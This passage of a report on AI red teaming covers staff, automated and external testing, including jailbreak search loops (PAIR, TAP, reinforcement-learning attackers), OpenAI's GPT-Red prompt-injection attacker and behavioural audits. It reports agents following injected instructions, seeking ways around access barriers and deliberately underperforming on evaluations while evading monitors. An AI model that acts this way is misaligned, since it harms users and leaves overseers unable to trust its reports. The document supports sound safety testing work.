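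This is a good reason to test the whole product, but it is weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are unnecessary. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't compare success rates for the two kinds of attack, and they were writing in January 2025, when most models were easy to jailbreak. By 2026 the best-protected models had become much harder to jailbreak, as FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models showed. Anyone who downloads an open model also has the full access that gradient-based attacks require, so its developer should test for those attacks too.

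### Anthropic's experts, from biology to cybersecurity

Some harms are too specialised for a general team to recognise. In July 2023 Anthropic reported on six months of work in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that such testing takes at least 100 hours of combined work by subject experts and language-model experts in each field. Causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, so one alarming answer is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The experts first had to define which information was dangerous and how accurate it would need to be, and then learn how to get past the model's refusals.

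The testers worked through a secure interface without the monitoring that applied to the public product. They found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, expert-level knowledge, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied, and saw signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic then changed its training process, which meaningfully reduced harmful answers, and added classifiers to the public product.

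More testing hasn't always given a clearer answer. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* describes a small controlled study of weapons-related planning that the company ran with its newest model in early 2025. Novices with the model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Expert red teamers who examined the model reached mixed conclusions.

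By 2026 Anthropic's Frontier Red Team was working largely on cybersecurity. It used Claude to look for vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's code and then tested whether the model could exploit them on its own, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). Its other projects include a scanner that finds flaws in open-source software. Much of this work measures what models can do or helps other people defend against them, rather than testing whether Claude's own safeguards hold. Anthropic tests those safeguards in other ways, including with an automated system. It finished comparing that system with its bug bounties in October 2026.

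### The skills a team needs

Together, these cases require people who can manipulate a language model, break into ordinary software, write their own test tools and judge answers in a specialist field. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*, Anthropic asks for deep security expertise, experience with AI agents and strong programming, and offers $320,000 to $850,000 a year. Few developers can afford many people at that salary. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that employees who do this work may have little linguistic, cultural, legal or ethical training, because companies don't reward it.

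Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to step away from disturbing material and get mental health support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends routines for leaving a role behind after playing an abuser or a victim, but adds that insecure contracts, poor health benefits and secrecy agreements make such measures harder to sustain.

### Access, secrecy and speed

A staff team's main advantage is that it can attack an unfinished system and examine its internals. The developer has to grant that access, though, and product teams don't always cooperate. One AI ethics specialist interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) said product teams hadn't given ethics staff an interface that matched what customers would use.

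Secrecy matters most when a finding is dangerous. Anthropic kept the details of its 2023 biology results private, and a developer that tests with its own staff has to trust fewer people with such material. Employees can also talk directly to the engineers who will fix the problem. With MAI-Image-1, staff could add a detector as soon as they saw what the filters had missed, then test the stronger version against a public benchmark.

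### Thinking like the builders

This closeness can also narrow what testers look for. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. A university researcher said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. An outside expert on a government project recalled a manager telling testers to avoid any attack already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. A tester at a social media company worked from a list of keywords, and the team's discussions never went beyond it.

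Most interviewees were young, more than half had under a year's experience, and several worked at universities. The study therefore shows how these problems arise but not how common they are at companies like Microsoft or Anthropic.

Microsoft's remedy is to keep its specialists separate from the product teams. The best test of this would be to have both groups attack the same product and compare their findings. Without that comparison, the case for separation rests mainly on accounts like these. One interviewee's company instead places particularly aggressive users among its professional testers.

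A developer can also rotate testers between products before they absorb the builders' assumptions, but each newcomer has to learn the product, and there is little evidence that rotation helps. Microsoft's second group found new risks in Bing Chat, but the change of testers may not explain this, because the group was also attacking a different version of the system. An easier option for the coding agent would be to withhold the design documents from half the testers for the first week. If they find problems that the informed half missed, the developer will know that familiarity with the design was causing testers to miss problems.

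### Pressure from the launch date

Testing often starts when it is hard to act on the results. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described work that began just before release. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win because it would avoid trouble later. Another team exploited a flaw the defenders could not fix to pause the sensors feeding an AI weather-prediction system, and furious managers ordered the testers to stop.

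The testers were often in a weak position to object. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, reports similar pressure at companies elsewhere. Lack of time often made checks for bias superficial, and leaders frequently resisted the staff's work when it would cost money or delay a launch.

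Starting earlier removes some of this pressure, and Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development. Where the team reports also matters. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes red teams that would challenge company strategy and present their findings directly to a board committee, separately from management's response. These teams would have no commercial stake in the plan going ahead and would not advise on how to carry it out. That last condition is too strict for AI testing, since testers need to explain a weakness to the engineers and then try to break the fix. They can do both without being responsible for the fix or the launch date.

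Anthropic has moved its Frontier Red Team away from product development. In March 2026 it put the team into the new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark as Head of Public Benefit, though the team's job advertisement places it in the company's Policy organisation. Either position should protect the team from a product manager's deadline. But the advertised work includes building demonstrations for policymakers, which may give the team an incentive to favour striking capabilities over dull flaws in a product. It would be sensible for most developers to have the team report to an executive whose targets don't depend on the launch, and to give it direct access to the board if that executive ignores a serious finding.

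Even a red team that reports to the right person may not be able to stop a release. At OpenAI and Microsoft, the testers supply evidence and someone else decides. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk from a highly capable model that it can't sufficiently reduce.

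Some evidence suggests that such findings can delay a launch. In February 2025 a trial suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then unreleased, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Red team members spent hours studying the results and still weren't sure the model was safe. Anthropic held it back for ten days, according to Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which summarises a TIME investigation.

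Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company's misuse classifiers had fallen short of the standard it thought a more capable model required. Anthropic also limited employees' use of the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could continue if progress was unsatisfactory by January. The 2025 case is more direct evidence for the value of staff testing, because the account of it connects the delay to the red team's work. Neither case shows that the team could have stopped the launch if the company's leaders had disagreed.

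### Languages and specialist fields

Even an independent team with plenty of time can't test what its members don't understand. Microsoft's red teamers speak 17 languages, according to *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (Siva Kumar, 2025), but Microsoft's test of the Phi-3.5 models for harmful content covered only Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Although Microsoft had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English, the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. But all four languages are widely documented. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that less well-documented languages need further study, and the operation that extracted private data began with prompts in one of them.

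People in different political and cultural settings may disagree about what is harmful, so translation alone isn't enough. Developers need testers who know both the language and the place.

Red teams usually bring in experts to test specialist fields. Microsoft's red team has done so in several operations when neither its members nor an automated judge could assess an answer, for example in medicine or chemical weapons. The best evidence that this helps is Anthropic's biology project, which led to changes in training and new classifiers, although nobody ran the same test without experts for comparison.

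Experts in a field may not know how people use AI in it. Ren and colleagues describe a company that asked psychologists to help develop a therapy chatbot. The psychologists supplied standard clinical questionnaires, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfying when they came from an AI, so the company shortened them. Experts need time with the system, which is part of the reason for Anthropic's 100 hours.

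No in-house team can have an expert in every field and region. In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It is also building an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities.

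## Automated red teaming

Software can attack a model hundreds of thousands of times and run the attacks again whenever the developer changes a safeguard, which no staff team can match. But an automated attacker tends to repeat one trick that works, and the software that judges the answers may mislabel harmless ones as harmful. People still have to design the search and check the results.

### How the loop works

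Nearly every method uses an attacker, a target and a judge. Suppose the developer of the homework helper wants to know whether pupils can get a finished essay out of it:

1. The attacker, usually a language model, reads its goal and writes a message to the helper.
2. The helper, which is the target, answers.
3. The judge, often another language model, scores the answer, say from 0 for a refusal to 10 for a complete essay.
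4. The software passes the score back to the attacker, often with the answer itself, and the attacker uses them to write its next message.

A plain request for an essay scores 0. The attacker then asks for an outline, which the helper may provide, and the score rises to 3. It rises to 9 when the attacker asks the helper to turn each point into a paragraph. The software saves the conversation and moves on to another subject.

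The attacker is usually a helpful-only model, because a safety-trained one may refuse to write attacks. The attacker can be weaker than its target. OpenAI's study *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao et al., 2024) used attackers the size of GPT-3.5 against the more capable GPT-4 Turbo.

The judge needs a precise question. In tests of indirect prompt injection, no general rule can identify a hijacked answer. Advice to exercise every day, for example, might be what one user asked for and a sign of hijacking for another. Beutel and colleagues had a language model write a separate yes-or-no question for each attack goal, such as whether the text urges daily exercise, and used the judge's estimated probability of "yes" as the score.

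### Sampling, refinement and variety

The simplest search uses no feedback. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model generate half a million questions one might ask a stranger, then put them to DeepMind's Gopher chatbot. A classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then added some feedback by showing the question-writing model five earlier questions as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as the first set.

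Sampling is easy to run, and Perez and colleagues usually needed only a few minutes to find a prompt for a new topic. If the target gives no harmful reply to hundreds of thousands of sampled questions, it is probably safe against questions of that kind. But this is little evidence of how it would handle attacks that the question-writing model would rarely produce.

Iterative refinement uses the result of each attempt to shape the next. In PAIR, the attacker reads the target's last refusal and rewrites the request to get past it. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) writes several versions at each step, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used both against Anthropic's models. PAIR ran in eight parallel streams of up to 12 rounds, and TAP went three levels deep. These methods make good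 use of near misses, but they can use all their attempts on variations of the first promising idea.

A third family of methods rewards variety directly, producing a collection of different attacks instead of a single best one. For the homework helper, the software could keep a grid with school subjects down the side and tactics, such as role-play or splitting up the task, across the top. Each cell holds the best attack found so far. The software picks one, has a language model alter it to fit another cell, tries it on the helper, and keeps the new version if it works better than the attack already in that cell.

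Beutel and colleagues point out that this kind of search requires people to specify in advance which differences matter, and it may never find a tactic that has no column in the grid. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), earlier work also needed attacks written by people to fill the first cells. An alternative is to reward attacks that differ from past ones, but *DiveR-CT* reports that such rewards can lose their effect as training continues.

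### Why rewarding success alone produces copies

The fourth family, reinforcement learning, changes the attacker itself. After each attempt, training makes the attacker more likely to write the kind of message that earned a high reward. Beutel and colleagues state the objective, in slightly simplified symbols, as:

choose A to maximise E[ R( M( A(g) ) ) ], with g drawn from G

Here g is a goal, such as getting advice on laundering money, and G is the source of goals. A(g) is the attack the attacker writes for that goal, M(A(g)) is the target's answer, R is the reward, and E is the average over many goals.

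Suppose the reward R is 1 for any harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the attacker writes attack a with probability π(a), and that attack works with probability s(a), its average reward is the sum of π(a) × s(a) over all attacks. This is a weighted average of the success rates, so the attacker maximizes it by always using its best attack. With three attacks that work 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, using them equally earns 0.85, while using only the first earns 0.90. The developer would want to fix all three weaknesses, but training pushes the attacker to use only the first attack, so it stops revealing the other two. The attacker can also ignore the goal, since any harmful answer earns the same reward.

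Both studies saw this happen. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker that drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had found that asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well. They had even included a penalty for drifting too far from the original question-writer, and weakening that penalty raised the success rate at the expense of variety. Beutel and colleagues measured the same trade-off in attempts to get unsafe answers from GPT-4 Turbo:

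| How the attacker learned | Success rate | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one example in its prompt, with no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Training that rewarded success, with a length penalty | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The full method, with rewards for variety | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Their full method multiplies four rewards:

R = R(success) × R(example) × R(difference) × R(length)

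The example term keeps the first attack for each goal close to a sample written for that goal, so the attacks differ because the samples do. The attacker then writes several more attacks for the same goal, and the difference term rewards each for being unlike the earlier ones. The difference term equals 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attack, so a near-copy with a similarity of 0.98 scores only 0.02 on this term, however well it works.

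Because the terms are multiplied, an attack has to do well on every one to score highly. If the software averaged success and difference instead, it would give half the maximum score to a completely new attack that failed or an exact copy of one that succeeded.

Differences between attacks are hard to measure because two attacks can use the same trick on different topics, such as asking for satirical newspaper columns about different crimes. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of the similarity measure that reflected the topic and compared what was left, which was mostly style. They added the length term because an attacker could otherwise make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

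The method worked less well than the table suggests. In the jailbreak tests, the multi-step attackers achieved their specific goals only about 3% of the time. They mostly learned to trigger the general moderation classifier, which supplied the other half of the success reward. Results also varied considerably between training runs. On indirect prompt injection, where the specific question was the only measure of success, the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained attacker. A developer copying this approach should have people read a sample of the attacks, because Beutel and colleagues found that a rival method's attacks scored reasonably well for variety but looked much alike to a human reader.

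### The search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

By 2026 OpenAI was using automated attackers on a much larger scale. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours of searching for universal jailbreaks, which would take one Nvidia A100 chip about 80 years. The company combined reinforcement learning, optimisation methods and searches that use more computing power on each attack.

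OpenAI used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test whether the best jailbreak it had found worked across different tasks and whether it made the model less capable. Capability matters because a jailbreak that confuses the model may unlock only poor answers. This one had almost no effect on capability when blocking was switched off, as GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it.

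In the first internal campaign, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks with the safeguards on. Success meant completing a task while evading every safeguard across hundreds of tool calls, which is much harder than getting one forbidden answer. OpenAI then strengthened the defences, and the success rate fell to 0%.

That zero applies to one attack. AISI found other universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Its testers had inside information about the safeguards, but their results show that even a search of this size missed some universal jailbreaks.

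For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks and also tried systematic variations of them. In the cyber tests, neither produced a qualifying attack on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing working exploits. But the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added defences against them.

One measured part of this work used about 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours. The figure leaves out the rest of the work and the computing power that the attackers used, so it does not show that OpenAI tested Astra less than GPT-5.6. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers accomplish more with the same computing power. Many of them could read the target's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which made weaknesses easier to find than from outside. GPU hours are therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search was unless the developer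 also reports what the attackers could see and which parts of the work it counted.

The Astra card also reports how resistance changes with the attacker's budget. With a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it resists all n. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the model would resist 100 attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures, but the calculation shows why a high average refusal rate may offer little protection against a persistent attacker.

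### An attacker that trains the defender

A developer can also train models on successful attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a group of defending models. Training rewarded GPT-Red for causing a valid failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and rewarded the defenders for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this kind.

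Each practice scenario had its own threat model, which specified what the attacker could control and what counted as success. GPT-Red might control the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. These limits kept it from earning rewards for attacks that no real outsider could carry out.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own private reasoning. Their success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In a live test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red also outperformed human red teamers in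 one comparison.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A low failure rate is expected against an attacker used in training, and it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle attackers that use different methods.

OpenAI partly addressed this problem when it tested Astra. Half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra still refused at high rates. Comparing Astra with older models is less informative because the attackers had written these prompts specifically to defeat past GPT models. OpenAI also had Astra tested against 1,810 prompt injection attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This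 is much less reassuring than the result of OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, in which Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, though the two figures measure different things.

### Automated behavioural audits

An automated behavioural audit places a model in many invented situations and looks for misconduct, such as lying to a user or exceeding its permissions, even when nobody has requested it. A jailbreak search, by contrast, looks for ways to obtain something forbidden. In an audit, an auditor model plays the user and invents details such as the results of the target's tool calls, and a judge model then scores the conversation. Anthropic uses this method, including for Claude Fable 5.1.

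OpenAI used this approach to test Astra's behaviour. In one test, an agent with a browsing task and no internet connection came across a simulated message board where posts encouraged it to reveal private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of trials and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. Another test checked whether the agent would look for a way around a barrier, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%.

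An audit can only find misconduct that its scenarios give the model a chance to commit. OpenAI kept revising the message-board scenario until it provoked bad behaviour, so the rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. In a separate test, Astra never attacked two planted services that would have let it cheat on difficult hacking exercises. OpenAI cautions that this result is limited evidence about its behaviour on other tasks.

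A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, which OpenAI lists among the limits of its results. Reading the model's private reasoning helps with this, but less than it used to, because Astra can control what appears in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it deliberately underperformed on evaluations without being detected.

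Models should find it harder to recognise a test when the situation is more realistic. OpenAI therefore also simulates a new model's release by giving it work that an older model has already done. For Astra, it used more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and had software label any misconduct. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This method covers ordinary work better than an invented scenario, but it can miss dangers that arise only when someone attacks the system.

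### Franco's test of three Claude models

Outsiders can also run automated searches. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, assembled 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including insults, cybersecurity and child safety. An open-source toolkit called HackAgent attacked Anthropic's models through their standard API, without access to their internals.

The first version of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) reported 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5, each confirmed by a majority of three judge models. The most successful attack worked on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. A later revision added Fable 5.1 and required at least four of five judges to agree. The confirmed totals fell to 1,315 for Opus 4.8 and 620 for Fable 5, while Fable 5.1 produced 1,282 under only two of the four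 attack families.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement (PAIR) | 7.7% of a partial set | 4.7% of a partial set | Not run |
| A single persuasive rewrite (PAP) | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and templates (H4RM3L) | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not run |

The rates are shares of attack attempts under the stricter rule. Attacks that adapted to the target's replies succeeded far more often than fixed disguises, which almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts against each of two models. Just over half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, so a long search added less than its length might suggest.

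This affects the choice of tools. garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, runs a library of mostly known attacks and checks the answers with automated detectors. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit, lets testers build their own attack loops, including multi-turn conversations. A scan for known weaknesses is useful as a regression test and may find plenty in a poorly protected model. Franco's evidence suggests that a clean scan using fixed disguises is a poor predictor of how a leading model would fare against an attacker that adapts.

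The averages hide large differences between subjects. On the two attack families that all three models faced, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded most often for phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, while 45.6% of psychological manipulation attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate overall but the highest of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%. Its cybersecurity rate was 0.28%, which fits FAR.AI's finding that it resisted attempts to get help with cyberattacks. A developer should therefore rerun the whole set after an update, even if the update was meant to fix only one category.

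Franco also found that Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage under that attack therefore came from not replying. Not replying still stops an attacker, but it may frustrate legitimate users, and the study doesn't measure wrongful refusals. The adjusted rates also aren't perfectly comparable, because each model replied to a different set of attempts.

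The apparent decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than the table suggests, because Franco used a newer attacker model for the second round. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates by similar amounts, but the persuasion rate rose far more than the tree-search rate, and child-safety failures under tree search fell. This argument isn't conclusive, because the success of a single persuasive message depends entirely on how well it is written, so an attacker that writes better might raise the persuasion rate most. Franco hasn't retested Fable 5 with the newer attacker, which would settle the question.

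Franco concludes that even the best-tested models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated attack. The results support this for some subjects, but the study didn't include the full production safeguards or measure whether the answers gave attackers anything they couldn't find elsewhere. Many of the confirmed answers might score low on a severity scale like Anthropic's.

### When the judge is wrong

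Even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms when successful attacks are rare. Suppose software makes 100,000 attempts and 100 succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failures will flag 90 successes and 999 failures.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Failed attempts | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
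| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged cases are real, or about 8%. If the developer published the judge's count unchecked, it would report an attack success rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%. Comparisons between models would also be misleading. The judge would still flag about 1,009 cases for a model with only 10 real successes, so a tenfold drop in successful attacks would look like a drop of 7%.

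Human reviewers therefore have to read the flagged cases and discard 999 of them. Reading all the flagged cases at five minutes each would take about 90 hours. Reviewers need to read whole answers because an opening can make an answer look safer or more harmful than it is. In a small sample of answers that all five judges had marked as harmful, Franco found that about a fifth began with a refusal, warning or educational framing, and most of those still supplied the forbidden content. For specialised subjects, reviewers also need enough expertise to tell a working answer from one that is confident but wrong.

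Next, the reviewers should group the 90 real successes by the weakness they exploit. All 90 may be versions of one trick, which engineers can fix together, or they may exploit a dozen separate weaknesses.

The ten missed successes are harder to find. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one. A more practical method is to lower the judge's threshold for a small part of the data and read the borderline cases. Reviewers can also estimate the judge's miss rate by mixing in known harmful answers and counting how many it flags, provided the planted answers resemble the real ones.

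Using more judges can reduce how much people have to read. If a second judge had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, requiring both to agree would leave 81 real successes and about ten false alarms. But real judges often make the same mistakes, and they may define "harmful" differently. Franco's five judges confirmed between 20.0% and 66.5% of the 6,840 answers they reviewed. In the earlier panel of three, one judge confirmed nearly everything, so a majority required only one other vote.

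The results depended heavily on how many of the five judges had to agree that an attack had succeeded. On the two attack families common to all three models, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one vote was enough, 5.8% if four were needed and 1.4% if all five were. Fable 5 was the safest model under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 changed with the number of votes required. No rule could count a successful attack that the first automated scorer had missed, because the judges saw only the answers that scorer had flagged.

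The problem gets worse when the attacker trains on the judge's scores, because an attacker rewarded for fooling the judge will look for answers that trigger false alarms. Beutel and colleagues consider this an open problem, though they saw some signs that narrower questions helped. A developer should at least use different judges for guiding the search and for the final count, and have people measure both judges' errors on a sample from that search, since an error rate measured on ordinary conversations may be far too low.

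## Testing by outside experts and government institutes

Outside testers can bring knowledge that a developer's staff lack, and they have less reason to hope for a good result. They can also confirm the results of the developer's own tests (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). But they depend on the developer for access and time, and often for money and permission to publish, so the terms they get partly determine what they find.

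### How OpenAI organises an external test

Ahmad and colleagues describe the procedure OpenAI had developed by November 2024. OpenAI's staff choose the initial areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know which new abilities to expect. For each area, they try to ask who might harm whom, and then look for people who can answer that question. For GPT-4, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For the image generator DALL-E 3, they were more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. The developer of the homework helper might recruit teachers, who know what a finished essay looks like at each age, and a few students who are good at getting around school software. The recruits can then add areas that the staff hadn't thought of.

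OpenAI then decides which version to give the testers. An early version leaves time to change the model's training, but it may be awkward to use, and later changes can make the findings obsolete. A nearly finished version may still lack the account monitoring that will apply to customers. Testers can examine the complete system only after its public release.

The interface affects what testers look for. Testers with API access can use programs to send prompts, while the ordinary product encourages them to behave like customers. OpenAI has also used a special platform that displays several answers side by side, which makes comparison faster but steers people towards set tasks. The testers' instructions describe the system, its known weaknesses and its safeguards. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets testers explore freely. For more structured tests, it may give them threat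 models written in advance.

Testers record their findings in a fixed form, usually with the prompt and answer or the whole conversation, the type of harm, a risk level and the reasons for that level. A record for the homework helper might contain the exchange that produced an essay, the category "finished schoolwork", the level "medium", and a note that the same approach worked in history but not in chemistry. Without the note, engineers would have to work out how far the weakness extends.

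Finally, OpenAI's staff turn some of the outside testers' findings into evaluations they can repeat. They first check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour, and if none does, they decide what the model should do. When outsiders tested GPT-4o's speech, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This could help a fraudster, and it was also a defect because the assistant should keep its preset voice. OpenAI used the recordings to build a test that detects departures from that voice. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' own. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to the image generator had refused each bad prompt or rewritten it sufficiently.

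Ahmad and colleagues admit six limits:

- Results go out of date as the developer changes the system.
- The work takes a lot of time and money, which smaller organisations may not have.
- Testers can suffer from thinking like attackers and reading harmful material.
- A newly discovered jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks.
- Early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.
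- As models improve, people need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is.

Money and care can reduce most of these problems, but the last one gets worse with every new model. OpenAI's procedure also ends with an evaluation and doesn't oblige the company to fix anything. Ahmad and colleagues recognise this gap and want someone outside the company to set thresholds and hold developers accountable for the risks testers discover.

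### SecureBio's 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the three weeks before its release in November 2026.

| Date | What happened | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio received access | 22 |
| 30 October | It delivered preliminary findings | 18 |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated versions | 11 |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report | 4 |
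| 17 November | OpenAI released the model | 0 |

SecureBio first measured what the model knew. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work, the early version scored about 61%, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6%, so even a qualified virologist may struggle to judge some of the model's answers. On other tests it did slightly better or worse than its predecessor, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological ability.

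These scores leave out questions the model refused to answer. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right, it scores 75%, although a user would receive only 45 correct answers. The score is suitable for measuring knowledge, but it overstates how much the protected product could help a customer.

SecureBio also gave the model two kinds of longer tasks. In the first, an agent had to rebuild published biological AI tools using only the scientific papers about them. The version without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across these tasks and in some cases beat the published results. In the second, the agent tried to evade the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on orders. SecureBio found the missing refusals in this second kind of task.

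| Version tested | Share of DNA-screening requests refused | What a tester with only this version would learn |
|---|---|---|
| No biological safeguards | 0% | How capable the model is |
| Early version, classifiers off | 2.1% | The model itself hardly ever refuses |
| Updated version, classifiers off | 100% | The model itself now refuses this task |
| Three versions with production safeguards | 100% | The product blocks this task |

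The 2.1% refusal rate doesn't count cases where the model replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and then carried on helping. SecureBio considered this substitution only a partial protection, because a user could apply the same advice to the dangerous sequence.

The production versions hid the problem, and the version with no safeguards couldn't have revealed it either, since nobody expects that version to refuse. SecureBio also needed its own earlier results to recognise the change. GPT-6 Astra had refused every request on this task with its classifiers off, so its successor's refusal rate of 2.1% was plainly a step backwards. A tester without those earlier results might have thought the developer had always relied on classifiers for this kind of request.

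SecureBio's early report mattered as much as its access. It delivered preliminary findings in four days, OpenAI took another week to supply updated versions, and the testers then had a week to check them and finish their report. If SecureBio had saved all its findings for the final report, OpenAI would have learned of the missing refusals only four days before the launch.

The retest shows that the repair worked on this benchmark. It is weaker evidence about related tasks, because a developer can train a model to refuse one kind of request without making it generally more careful. SecureBio reduces this risk by keeping some test questions entirely private, giving developers overall scores so they can't tune a model to particular tasks, and forbidding them to train on any part of its tests.

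SecureBio had less time with GPT-5.5, which it could access from 2 to 9 April 2026 with the biological filter switched off. The updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 11 days after access began, so a repair on that schedule would have come after the GPT-5.5 access ended. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators sometimes get days instead of weeks, and often share a single connection to the model that limits how many requests they can send.

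That limit is a bigger problem for testing agents than for testing chatbots. Suppose three groups share a limit of 1,000 requests an hour, and one of them wants to ask four versions of a model 300 questions, ten times each. It has to send 12,000 requests, which takes 36 hours at a third of the limit. If the group also runs 20 agent tasks ten times on each version, and each run takes 200 requests, it needs another 160,000 requests. Those would take 20 days, which is longer than SecureBio had between first access and final report.

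### What the government institutes could see

In 2025 the UK's AISI had much deeper access to OpenAI's biological safeguards than a customer could get. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only models and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. AISI's testers could also read the reasoning of the monitor models that flag dangerous conversations. A tester with this access can see which part of a failed request triggered the monitor and change it, while an ordinary attacker sees only the refusal and has to guess the cause.

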